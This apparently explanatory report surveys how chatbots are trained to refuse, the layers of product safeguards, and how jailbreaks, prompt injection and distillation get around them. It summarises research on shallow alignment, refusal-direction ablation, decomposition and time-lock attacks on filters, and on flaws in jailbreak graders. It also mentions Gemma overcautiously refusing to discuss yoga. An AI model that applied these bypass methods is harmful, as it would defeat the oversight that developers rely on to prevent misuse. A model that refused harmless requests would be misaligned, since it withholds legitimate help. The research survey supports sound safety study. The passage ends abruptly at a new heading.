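# Jailbreaking Deployed Chatbots and Copying Them by Distillation

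## How chatbots are taught to refuse, and what users can take from them

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products that companies run on large language models, programs that have learned to produce text from vast amounts of it. Companies train these models to decline certain requests, such as those for help making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Users can often get the help anyway by putting the request in a form the model doesn't decline, which is called jailbreaking. They can also collect a model's answers in bulk and train a second model on them, which is a form of distillation. The second model gains some of the first one's abilities, and the first company has no control over how anyone uses them.

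Neither practice involves breaking into the company's computers. Both follow from the way companies make chatbots and offer them to the public.

### How a chat model is made

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides model development into stages, the most expensive of which is pretraining. The developer gathers text from across the internet, removes duplicates and some harmful material, and trains a neural network on billions or trillions of examples to predict what comes next in the text. Whenever the network predicts badly, the training algorithm slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the result is called a base model.

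A base model has learned a great deal from pretraining, but not how to hold a conversation. In an example from a University of New Mexico teaching page, someone writes that they feel overwhelmed with work and asks what to do. The base model continues the message as if it were a passage of text, because nothing in pretraining marked it as one side of a conversation. It replies as an assistant would only after a second stage of training, called post-training.

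Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer continues training the model on a much smaller set of well-written example conversations so that it learns to produce similar replies. The developer then trains the model on preferences. In the common method, which Aalto University summarises in its course on language models, people compare alternative answers, their choices are used to train a separate reward model to score answers, and the developer adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well. Developers can also have another AI model compare the answers using written principles, which is cheaper than paying people. For mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, they reward correct answers directly.

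Models learn to refuse through this same process. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a New York Times article from May 2026, describes how companies show a model thousands of requests that it should not answer so that it learns to recognise similar ones. The method works only in part because of how the training shapes the model. Refusal also competes with everything else that post-training instils, above all helpfulness. A model that refused every question about poisons would be useless to a toxicologist or a worried parent. Developers therefore measure both how safely a model handles unsafe requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, and OpenAI presented its GPT-6 Astra model as an improvement on both.

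Refusal training mostly leaves a model's underlying knowledge intact. Companies keep "helpful-only" versions of their models for testing, which lack the safeguards and will assist with nearly anything. A developer can try to keep dangerous material out of the pretraining data. Bengio and colleagues consider such filtering effective against some unwanted abilities, but it is expensive and error-prone at internet scale, and much of what a weapon-maker would want to know is ordinary science that other users need.

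### The layers of a product

What the public uses is more than a model. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and filters. The measures against misuse in such a product, its safeguards, usually come in four layers:

- Refusal training, which sits in the model's weights and goes wherever they go.
- The system prompt, a page or more of standing instructions that the company places ahead of every conversation.
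- Classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models that read inputs, outputs or the main model's internal activity and block what looks harmful.
- Account monitoring, in which software and staff look through traffic for signs of misuse, often after the event, and the company restricts or bans the accounts responsible.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes much the same arrangement, except that the model refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts the company assesses as higher risk. Two people can therefore ask the same model the same question and get different answers. The safeguards are layered so that an attacker has to defeat all of them. An Anthropic spokesperson told the New York Times that "bypassing one doesn't bypass the others."

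The system prompt is the simplest of these layers, but it can substantially reduce harmful replies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a test on clearly harmful requests in seven languages, with the company's production classifiers switched off. The model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of them without a system prompt and to 99.53% with the claude.ai app's system prompt, which cut failures from about one request in 19 to about one in 200. Refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects rose only from zero to 0.34%. The graders were strict and counted many replies as failures because they included practical detail, even though they discouraged drug use. The test used single requests rather than sustained attempts to trick the model.

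Because most of the layers of protection lie outside the weights, a company can sell one model with different degrees of protection. Anthropic openly does this with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, but Mythos has looser safeguards in fields such as biology and is available only to people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. When Fable's classifiers flag a request about hacking, most of Anthropic's interfaces pass it to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which may still answer it.

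### Apps, APIs and open weights

The number of layers a user encounters depends on how they reach the model. Someone who types into a company's app encounters all four. An API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model on its owner's servers, is meant for developers building their own products. These developers write their own system prompt or use none, which is why Anthropic urges them to add safety instructions. The owner can still run classifiers on the traffic and close the account. A short script can also send thousands of questions through an API overnight.

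Anyone can download, run and retrain the parameters of an open-weight model, and refusal training is the only safeguard that comes with them. The user decides whether to add a system prompt or a classifier, and the developer has no account to ban. Users can also remove the refusal training. The Star describes a tool called Heretic that does this with very little effort; a year earlier, according to Noam Schwartz of the security company Alice, it had been "very complicated". Developers cannot recall the weights after publishing them. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones in early 2026, so the models users can get this way are quite capable.

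### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input, or series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Some jailbreaks ask the model to play a character without rules. Others approach the forbidden subject in small, innocent-looking steps, or use a second model to reword a request until the first one answers it. Many work for one question and fail on the next. Companies worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons or hacking. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it suspected no provider could currently make a model perfectly resistant to all types of jailbreaks.

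Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, though people often confuse the two. In prompt injection, a third party plants text that changes what the model does. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarise a web page, and the page's author has hidden an instruction in it to disclose any confidential material the chatbot can see. If the chatbot obeys, the user is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user wants the forbidden output. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined "prompt injection" in 2022, says it requires an application that joins a developer's trusted instructions to untrusted text, while jailbreaking is an attack on the safety measures of the model itself (Willison, 2024).

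Jailbreaking and prompt injection have something in common. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that current language models enforce no security boundary between an application's instructions and the other text in the same prompt. Some writers, including Blue41, a security group at the Belgian university KU Leuven, therefore use "prompt injection" for both. The terms are worth keeping apart because the defences differ. A company has the user's full cooperation when protecting them from a malicious web page, but not when the user is the attacker.

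### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher has already produced good answers, so the student doesn't have to find them by trial and error. Most distillation is ordinary. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that the leading companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run.

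"Distillation" once had a narrower meaning. In the technique that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, a student model learns to match the probabilities a teacher model assigns to all possible outputs, not just the output it gives. A company can do this with its own models, but outsiders cannot, because commercial APIs do not expose the necessary numbers, as the newsletter Interconnects points out. Outsiders instead collect written answers and train the student to reproduce them. This conveys less information per question but requires only what a paying customer receives. Companies also often hide or summarise the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working through a problem, probably in part to prevent distillation.

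An imitation model is a student model whose teacher belongs to someone else. Terms of service usually forbid customers to use a model's outputs to build a competitor. According to Interconnects, academics and small American developers worried about this clause in 2022 and 2023, but stopped because no company had acted against the smaller model builders. Companies now complain about distillation campaigns, which are organised, large-scale efforts to query a model, without its owner's permission, to collect training data.

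Both problems are nearly as old as the modern chatbot. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, and within weeks users were sharing role-play prompts that got round its refusals. The best known, "Do Anything Now", told the model to act as a system without restrictions. Developers have since trained their models to resist it, but the United States Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) warns that role-play can still succeed, especially when combined with other techniques. The first cheap imitation models came in the spring of 2023, when academic groups released Alpaca and Vicuna, small models trained to chat using answers from OpenAI's models.

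### Why the two belong together, and who does them

Jailbreaking and distillation both need ordinary access to a model's answers, and both weaken the owner's control over what the model's abilities are used for. After a jailbreak, the model is still on the company's servers, so the company can find the conversation, train against the method and ban the user. After a successful distillation, the ability is in weights that someone else holds, and the company cannot get back the answers even if it closes the accounts.

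The requests also differ. A classifier can look for a jailbreak's forbidden aim, even when the wording conceals it, but a request made for distillation may have nothing wrong with it. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Any customer might send that, and the company became suspicious only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Jailbreaking can also be a means of distillation. OpenAI has accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of jailbreaking OpenAI's API to obtain hidden reasoning traces as training material.

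How much this matters depends on who is doing it. A novice with a harmful aim, little knowledge of the subject and no particular skill with language models stands to gain the most from a chatbot's help. Novices are also the least able to invent a jailbreak, so they depend on methods that others have published. One answer would rarely be enough for them. In May 2025, Anthropic described the would-be weapon-makers its safeguards were meant to stop, and expected them to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. The company therefore worries more about a reusable method than about a phrase that happens to work once.

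A skilled attacker may be good at finding new ways around safeguards, know the harmful subject well, or both. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks treats these skills separately, because an experienced hacker may be unskilled with chatbots, and a gifted jailbreaker may be unable to tell whether an exploit works. For an expert in the subject, the question is how much uplift the model gives, meaning how much more a person can do with it than with the other tools available. Anthropic uses the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before anyone else would have given an attacker a great deal of uplift, but one that finds it today gives none, because every scanner already detects it. Skilled attackers also affect what novices can do, since some publish their jailbreaks while others keep them secret so that companies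 will not block them.

A rival company that distils a chatbot wants the model's general abilities, such as writing software or reasoning through long problems, for its own product. It has engineers, money and computing power, and may not intend to harm anyone but a competitor. Academics and hobbyists also distil other people's models, on a smaller scale. Refusal training does little to stop a rival, because the chatbot is meant to provide most of what the rival wants.

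## Why refusal training fails: theory and studies of model internals

Refusal training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, so a jailbreak only has to get the model to use an ability it still has. Since 2023, researchers have tried to explain why this is so often easy. Some have studied how the training works and what it changes inside a model. Others have tried to prove that whole classes of defence must fail, whatever the details of the model.

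### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced jailbreaks to two faults in how companies train chatbots. One, which they called competing objectives, is that a chatbot learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these aims usually agree but can conflict. Attackers exploit this by wording a request so that refusing it would go against something else the model has learned.

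One family of attacks gets the model to open its answer with an agreeable phrase. Wei and colleagues explain that the model follows this instruction because it looks harmless, and developers penalise models for refusing harmless instructions. The model is then unlikely to refuse the request itself, because in the text used for pretraining, people who have just agreed to something rarely decline in the next sentence. When the researchers replaced the agreeable phrase with a plain greeting, the attack worked against GPT-4 on two of 32 harmful requests, down from seven. Another family forbids the usual wording of refusals. It worked on eight of the 32 requests, and on none when the researchers reversed the rules.

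The other fault is mismatched generalisation, which means that pretraining covers a much wider range of text than refusal training does. A model learns ciphers, rare languages and odd file formats from the internet, but its refusal training consists mostly of ordinary requests in ordinary prose. It may therefore answer a harmful request if the request comes in a form that it understands but that its refusal training never covered. Wei and colleagues tested this with a standard encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-3.5 Turbo could make little sense of the encoded requests, but GPT-4, the more capable model, understood them and gave harmful answers to about a third.

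Making models larger therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself, since refusal training has to cover each new ability. Scale doesn't remove competing objectives either. Developers penalise a chatbot during training for drifting too far from its base model, which helps it keep its abilities but creates a trade-off between safety and pretraining. Patching individual attacks also had limited value. Anthropic appeared to have trained Claude v1.3 against harmful role-play, and every role-play attack in the study failed on it, but at least one other method worked for each of the 32 requests. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a filter that cannot decode a message cannot detect harmful content in it.

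They could not inspect the training of GPT-4 or Claude, so they inferred the causes from which attacks worked. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the two causes as a hypothesis and describes the specific reasons for failure as "insufficiently understood". Later results mostly fit the hypothesis, however. *HauntAttack* (2025) tested versions of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, after other researchers had given them extra safety training. On one version, the success rate of an older attack fell from 91.6% to zero. The success rate of a new attack, which buries the harmful request in a reasoning problem, fell from 81.5% to 44.3% with one set of problems and from 90.4% to 10.6% with another, so refusals had carried over to the unfamiliar form, but unevenly. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*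 (2026) applies the same idea to combined techniques, which may succeed together even when a model resists each one alone, because the combination is less like anything in its training.

Companies seem to have narrowed part of the gap. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that disguised wording was the least effective of four groups of techniques. Misrepresenting the purpose of a request worked better. This is harder to train away because legitimate users may need the same help. The Star reports that the security firm LayerX got Claude to attack a computer network by saying that the firm was testing the network's defences. Training Claude to refuse such requests might also stop companies from using it to test their own networks.

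### Shallow alignment

If an agreeable opening can undo a refusal, training may have changed the model's behaviour less than it seems. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) measured the change in two small open-weight chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The paper compared the chat models' probabilities with those of their base models at each position in an answer.

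Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two sets of probabilities:

D = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

Here p(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token v, q(v) is the probability that the base model gives it, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. D is zero when the two models' probabilities are the same and grows as they differ. The researchers used a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo to write harmful answers to 330 requests, then computed D along those answers so that both models were always continuing the same text. D was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, which means the two models' predictions were similar once a harmful answer was under way.

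Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Training can make this product zero by driving the first factor to zero, even if the second stays at one. The model then looks safe in ordinary tests, but an attack that gets it past the first token also gets the rest of the harmful answer.

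A second experiment showed how much a reply's opening matters. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. When the researchers made the base models start with stock refusals too, harmful answers from the Llama base model fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, and those from the Gemma base model fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. The base models had already learned from pretraining that a text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one, so refusal training can get most of its effect by teaching only the opening.

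The usual training doesn't push a model further than that. People who write example refusals don't write half a harmful answer and then break off. In preference training, the reward model scores answers the chatbot produces, and once those nearly always open with a refusal, the later parts of a harmful answer are rarely corrected. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that the first training update barely changes the later positions in an answer, which leaves the next update just as weak there, and so on. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the problem to training signals concentrating on early tokens, and finds this in both supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

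Qi and colleagues proposed training on the missing cases. They wrote 256 "safety recovery examples", each pairing a harmful request with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases the refusal came immediately, and in the other half it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. To keep the model useful, they also included ordinary requests paired with its own earlier replies. When given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat completed it 57.0% of the time before this training and 4.5% afterwards. It did almost as well as before on a general test of helpfulness. But automatically optimised strings of characters, which are meant to induce an agreeable opening indirectly, still succeeded 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%. Shallowness therefore explains much of the weakness, but not all of it.

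Researchers are still working on the problem. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages nearly tripled the suppression of unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still relies on an early intervention, but has the model write a short assessment and a decision before it answers. The effect of the safety training then spreads across the assessment and peaks around the decision, instead of depending on a stock phrase.

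### The refusal direction

A model can continue a harmful answer even when its internal activity contains signs that the answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that these signs grow clearer as the answer goes on, provided that researchers insert the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's reply and read the model's activity at that point.

A model might represent refusal in its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of its network computes for every token. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers have found that some features of text, such as sentiment, correspond to directions in this space.

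Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction of this kind for refusal. They recorded a model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged each group and took the difference:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

The result, r, points from the typical harmless instruction towards the typical harmful one. The researchers calculated r at every layer and at several positions just before the answer, then kept the version that best controlled refusal on separate examples. They did this for 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

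Adding r to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the part of the activations along r largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Their scores in general knowledge, science and mathematics barely changed, but their accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell by a point or more.

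The direction r did not account for every refusal. When Arditi and colleagues removed it from Llama-2 7B, the model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests without its default system prompt but only 22.6% with the prompt. In one small Qwen model, a jailbreak consisting of an optimised string of characters cut the activity along r to about the level of a harmless request. The parts of the network that contributed most to r had shifted attention from the harmful instruction to the string. The researchers tested only one string in one model for this analysis, and they describe their work as closer to an existence proof than a full account. They also leave open what r represents, which could as easily be "harm" or "danger" as refusal.

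Later work has separated some of these meanings. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, so a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. The same summary reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found whole families of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, but pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Models therefore represent refusal with more than one direction, though one can still be enough to control the behaviour. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted the refusal direction again from two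 newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and used it as a measuring tool.

### Models that reason about the rules

The chat models in these early studies answered immediately, but many current models write a reasoning trace first, and developers have tried to use it for safety. OpenAI's version, called deliberative alignment, teaches the model the company's written safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. In principle, this could help with all of the causes above. A model that works out what a request is for might recognise a harmful aim in an unfamiliar form, and it has a chance to correct itself after a bad start.

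There is some evidence that a model's written reasoning affects whether it refuses. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful requests that one small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, always refused, and pushed its activations away from refusal. The model complied with 39% of the requests when its original reasoning trace was left in place and 70% when it had no trace, so the original reasoning had been helping the model refuse. When the model wrote a new trace under the same push, compliance reached 94%. The researchers then removed the push but kept the new trace, and the model still complied with 48%. In this model, refusal depended on both the activations and the text of the reasoning, which makes editing the activations less effective but lets attackers target the reasoning too.

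The trace influences the answer, but the model may not be deliberating in it. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied four open-weight reasoning models and found that the decision whether to refuse mostly came before the reasoning. A simple classifier, trained on the activations at the first token of the trace, predicted whether the model would eventually refuse. Its scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The word the model had written at that point was almost useless for predicting the outcome.

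Ri and colleagues acknowledge that an early prediction might only mean that most requests are easy to judge. Their next experiment gives stronger evidence that the outcome is settled early. They cut each trace off after its first fifth and had the model answer from there several times. The answers nearly always agreed on whether to refuse, and letting the reasoning continue rarely changed the outcome. Many traces contained apparent changes of mind, but about 74% of these came when the outcome was already nearly fixed.

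Turning on reasoning changed the models' usual response for at most 30% of requests, and it made no model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Qwen, Olmo and Phi models became more likely to answer in general, while GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to refuse. Ri and colleagues also tested methods meant to encourage deliberation about safety, which mainly made the models refuse more harmless requests.

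The two studies are compatible, because a reasoning trace can keep a model's decision stable, as Yang and colleagues found, even if the model didn't make the decision there. Both studies used open-weight models of modest size, so neither shows how well deliberative alignment works in the largest commercial models, whose owners don't release the unaltered reasoning. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025), where models derive safety guidelines from their own errors, cites assessments in which stronger reasoning alone did not remove the risk of jailbreaks.

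### Behaviours that keep some probability

Better training might reduce all these weaknesses. Several theoretical papers argue that some weakness must remain. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, consider training that makes a bad behaviour rare but not impossible. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

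P₋ behaves badly and P₊ behaves well. The number α is the weight of the bad source before any prompt, and safety training makes it small. A prompt works like evidence about which source the text comes from. Every sentence that is more typical of P₋ than of P₊ moves weight towards P₋, and these effects multiply. Suppose α is one in a million and each sentence of a prompt is a hundred times as likely under P₋ as under P₊. After three sentences the odds are about even, and after five the bad source dominates.

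The prompt length needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. In this example, the attacker would need about one and a half more sentences if the bad behaviour were a thousand times rarer. A protective system prompt raises the length needed in proportion to the system prompt's own length, and having the company pick the best of several answers raises it only slightly. Wolf and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama 2 13B Chat and found that the model lost its good behaviour after roughly three suitable sentences. However, they tested traits such as agreeableness, and they could not extract a real P₋ from the model, so they generated the prompts with a copy they had trained to behave badly.

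An attacker with only a chat window has no such copy. The theorem proves that a suitable prompt exists if the model divides into two distinguishable sources and the bad one stays bad whatever the prompt. It does not prove that anyone can find the prompt easily or that it will fit within a product's length limit. The theorem also concerns the model's behavior, not the accuracy of its answers, and a badly behaved model may still lack the knowledge to help with a weapon. It does not cover a classifier outside the model that checks the conversation.

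### Harmful tasks in harmless parts

Even a model that refused every harmful request could still supply the pieces of a harmful task. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) observe in *LLM Censorship* that a complex text consists of parts and a structure that joins them, so a user can ask for the parts in separate conversations and put them together elsewhere. Their main example is ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Its individual functions can be harmless, and ordinary programs need similar ones. If a filter checks conversations one at a time, it has no harmful request to block, and blocking the parts anyway would also block ordinary programmers.

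In the extreme case, the argument applies to any text, because an attacker could ask for it one letter at a time and no useful model can refuse to write letters. But an attacker who knows which letters to ask for, and in what order, already has the forbidden text. The attacker has to know how the pieces fit together, or learn it from somewhere, and how much the model adds varies from task to task. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend judging the risk case by case. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that splitting tasks gave attackers a modest gain on cybersecurity questions and a larger one on biology.

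The natural countermeasure is to examine all of a user's requests together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) accepts that this can work when the company correctly groups the requests from one attack. But an attacker may spread them over identities that the company cannot connect. If legitimate users' requests for the same information arrive in equally unconnected groups, the company must treat both alike, so stronger protection necessarily brings more false positives. The severity of this trade-off depends on how legitimate customers normally behave, which a company would have to learn from its own traffic.

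Glukhov and colleagues add two arguments about filters. One uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. No filter can therefore identify all malicious code. However, the theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, and a filter that can't decide every case could still catch most malicious code.

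The other argument is that if a model can put its answer into any reversible code the user chooses, any harmless-looking output might be a harmful one in disguise, so a filter that sees only outputs must allow all of them or none. This assumes that the model applies arbitrary codes without error, and it doesn't cover filters that also see the request or the activations. Glukhov and colleagues want companies to treat misuse as a computer security problem, where access controls and user monitoring are normal.

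### The computational limits of filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, ask whether a fast filter can protect a slower and more powerful model. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which encrypt a message so that decrypting it takes a set amount of computation. In their version, the solver must square a number t times in a row, each time keeping the remainder after division by n. Extra computers don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the previous one. Whoever made the puzzle can take a shortcut, because they know the two large primes whose product is n.

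The attacker seals a harmful request in such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in an innocent-looking prompt. Any prompt involves many arbitrary choices of wording, and the attacker lets the digits of the sealed message determine them. To a reader without the time to solve the puzzle, these choices look as random as those in an innocent prompt. The model has enough computing power to recover the request and carry it out, but a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle, so it cannot distinguish the attacker's prompt from an innocent one.

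Ball and colleagues invented the model in this proof, which looks for sealed messages in its users' wording and obeys them. They concede that such behaviour may be "contrived". They prove that for some models no efficient prompt filter can work, on the unproven but widely held assumption that nobody can solve the puzzles faster. They don't prove this for any existing chatbot. A second theorem covers output filters, including those with more computing power than the model, but only where the harm in an answer is itself very hard to detect.

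Ball and colleagues defend contrived examples by pointing to a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that seemed equally theoretical until thieves used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. That is a reason to take the possibility seriously, though the encoded requests that Wei and colleagues sent to GPT-4 are a closer and more practical example of the same imbalance between a model and a simple filter.

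A company can reduce the imbalance by paying for a better filter. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) used a second copy of the same model to screen prompts. The copy was very effective against some jailbreaks that worked on the model itself, including one that succeeded about 60% of the time without the filter. Competing objectives plausibly explain this, since the filter only has to judge a request and doesn't also have to fulfil it.

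### From theorems to products

An impossibility theorem applies to a product only if the product meets its assumptions, and most products combine defences in ways the theorems don't cover. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026), for instance, proves limits only for wrappers that process a prompt before the model sees it. The proof assumes that the wrapper leaves harmless prompts usable and that a small change in the prompt produces only a small change in the wrapper's output. It doesn't cover safety training, human review, combinations of defences, or filters that simply block or allow a prompt. The paper warns against reading its result as proof that defence is futile.

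Guarantees of safety also depend on assumptions that can fail. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) offers a defence with a theoretical guarantee that works even on models whose weights are secret. Like related methods, it alters the prompt to disrupt the attack. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) audited the premises behind several defences, including some of this kind. One guarantee assumes that an attack fails once enough of its characters change, which suits the brittle strings that computers generate. Another method hides some of the words and has a model fill them in, on the unstated premise that this removes whatever remains of the attack. The audit found that this premise fails when the attack lies in the meaning of the request.

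Studies of model internals face a different difficulty because outsiders cannot inspect the leading commercial models. The Star reports that all the leading companies use the same basic techniques to build in refusals, so shallow alignment and refusal directions probably have counterparts in their products. Outsiders cannot tell how strong those counterparts are. Customers also cannot edit the activations of a model on a company's servers, and they can supply the first words of its answer only if the company offers that feature, as Anthropic did in 2024.

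The main limitation of the theorems is that they contain no term for the effort or risk of an attack. They treat a jailbreak that a teenager can copy from a website the same as one that takes a specialist months to find, and they leave out the chance that the company will notice and close the account. Researchers can measure these things for a deployed product only by attacking it.

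## Laboratory experiments on jailbreaks

To test a jailbreak, researchers usually take a set of requests that a model should refuse, rewrite each one using the attack, send the rewritten requests to a target model and have a grader judge the answers. The grader is usually another language model, because human graders are slow and expensive. The attack success rate is the share of requests that the grader counts as answered.

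Each of these choices can greatly change the result. The attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, was 2.86% in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026), 15% in an experiment by Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, and 94% in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025). These experiments used different requests, attacks and graders, so their results don't contradict one another, but no single figure describes how well the model resists jailbreaks in general.

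### Requests and graders

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found many faults in the sets of requests that researchers were using to test jailbreaks. In AdvBench, a popular set written by a language model, 24 of the 520 requests asked for bomb-making instructions, so an attack that worked on bombs got credit 24 times. Another set included a question about cannabis that GPT-4 answered without any jailbreak. A third asked for classified information about nuclear weapons, which a model cannot supply unless its training data contained it. Souly and colleagues assembled 313 requests that the leading models refused and that had answers a grader could check.

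A more serious fault was that many graders counted any answer that did not openly refuse as a success. One earlier paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time against GPT-4, and quoted the start of what looked like bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this and read the full answers, they found nothing usable about explosives. The model had complied, but its answers were mostly vague or incoherent.

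Their own grader, StrongREJECT, therefore scores how useful an answer is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings, for how specific and how convincing the answer is, run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that doesn't refuse but has no specific or convincing content. An answer that doesn't refuse and is rated 0.75 for being convincing and 0.25 for being specific scores 0.5.

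To compare graders, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers produced with 17 jailbreaks. A simple search for refusal phrases scored the answers 0.48 higher than the people did, on a scale from 0 to 1, while StrongREJECT scored them only 0.01 higher. The phrase search also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order, placing those that people found least useful near the top.

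Part of the reason is that a jailbreak can make a model less capable. Souly and colleagues ran two experiments to isolate this effect, and rewriting prompts with jailbreak methods significantly reduced the model's ability to respond well in both. This matters most for difficult tasks. Someone who wants help breaking into a website needs a jailbreak that leaves the model's programming skill intact, and checking only for refusals does not measure that skill.

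Newer graders are better but still disagree. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six of them on answers that people had already labelled. In one set of 330 answers where GPT-4o mini had not refused, people had judged 73 to be successful jailbreaks. The grader from JailbreakBench, a widely used benchmark, matched the human labels on 85.5% of the answers, but about a third of the answers it counted as successes were failures. The most accurate grader, JADES, splits each request into smaller questions and checks the answer against each one. It wrongly counted only 3.9% of the failures as successes.

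Even that error rate matters when real successes are rare. Suppose an attack succeeds on 20 of 1,000 requests, and the grader marks all 20 correctly but also passes 3.9% of the 980 failures. It then counts about 38 failures as successes, and the measured rate is nearly 6% instead of 2%. A low measured success rate can therefore consist mostly of grading errors unless someone checks the answers by hand.

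Graders also have to decide how to score partial answers. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju put 81 harmful requests through 13 techniques, which gave 3,312 test cases across their three models. They sorted the answers into four levels: full refusal, a partial leak, a leak of most of the information, and full compliance. The attack success rate was 22.6% when they counted only full compliance, and 52.7% when they scored the four levels as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 and took the average.

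Most of the gap comes from answers that supplied most of the requested information, which get two thirds of a point in the weighted count and none in the strict one. For techniques that misrepresent the purpose of a request, GPT-5's rate was 7% by the strict count and 62% by the weighted one. Neither count is right for every purpose, because half of a propaganda article may be nearly as useful as the whole, while instructions missing a crucial step may be useless. The grader in this experiment also received only the general category of harm, not the original request, so it could not check whether an answer did what the attacker asked.

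### Ordinary persuasion

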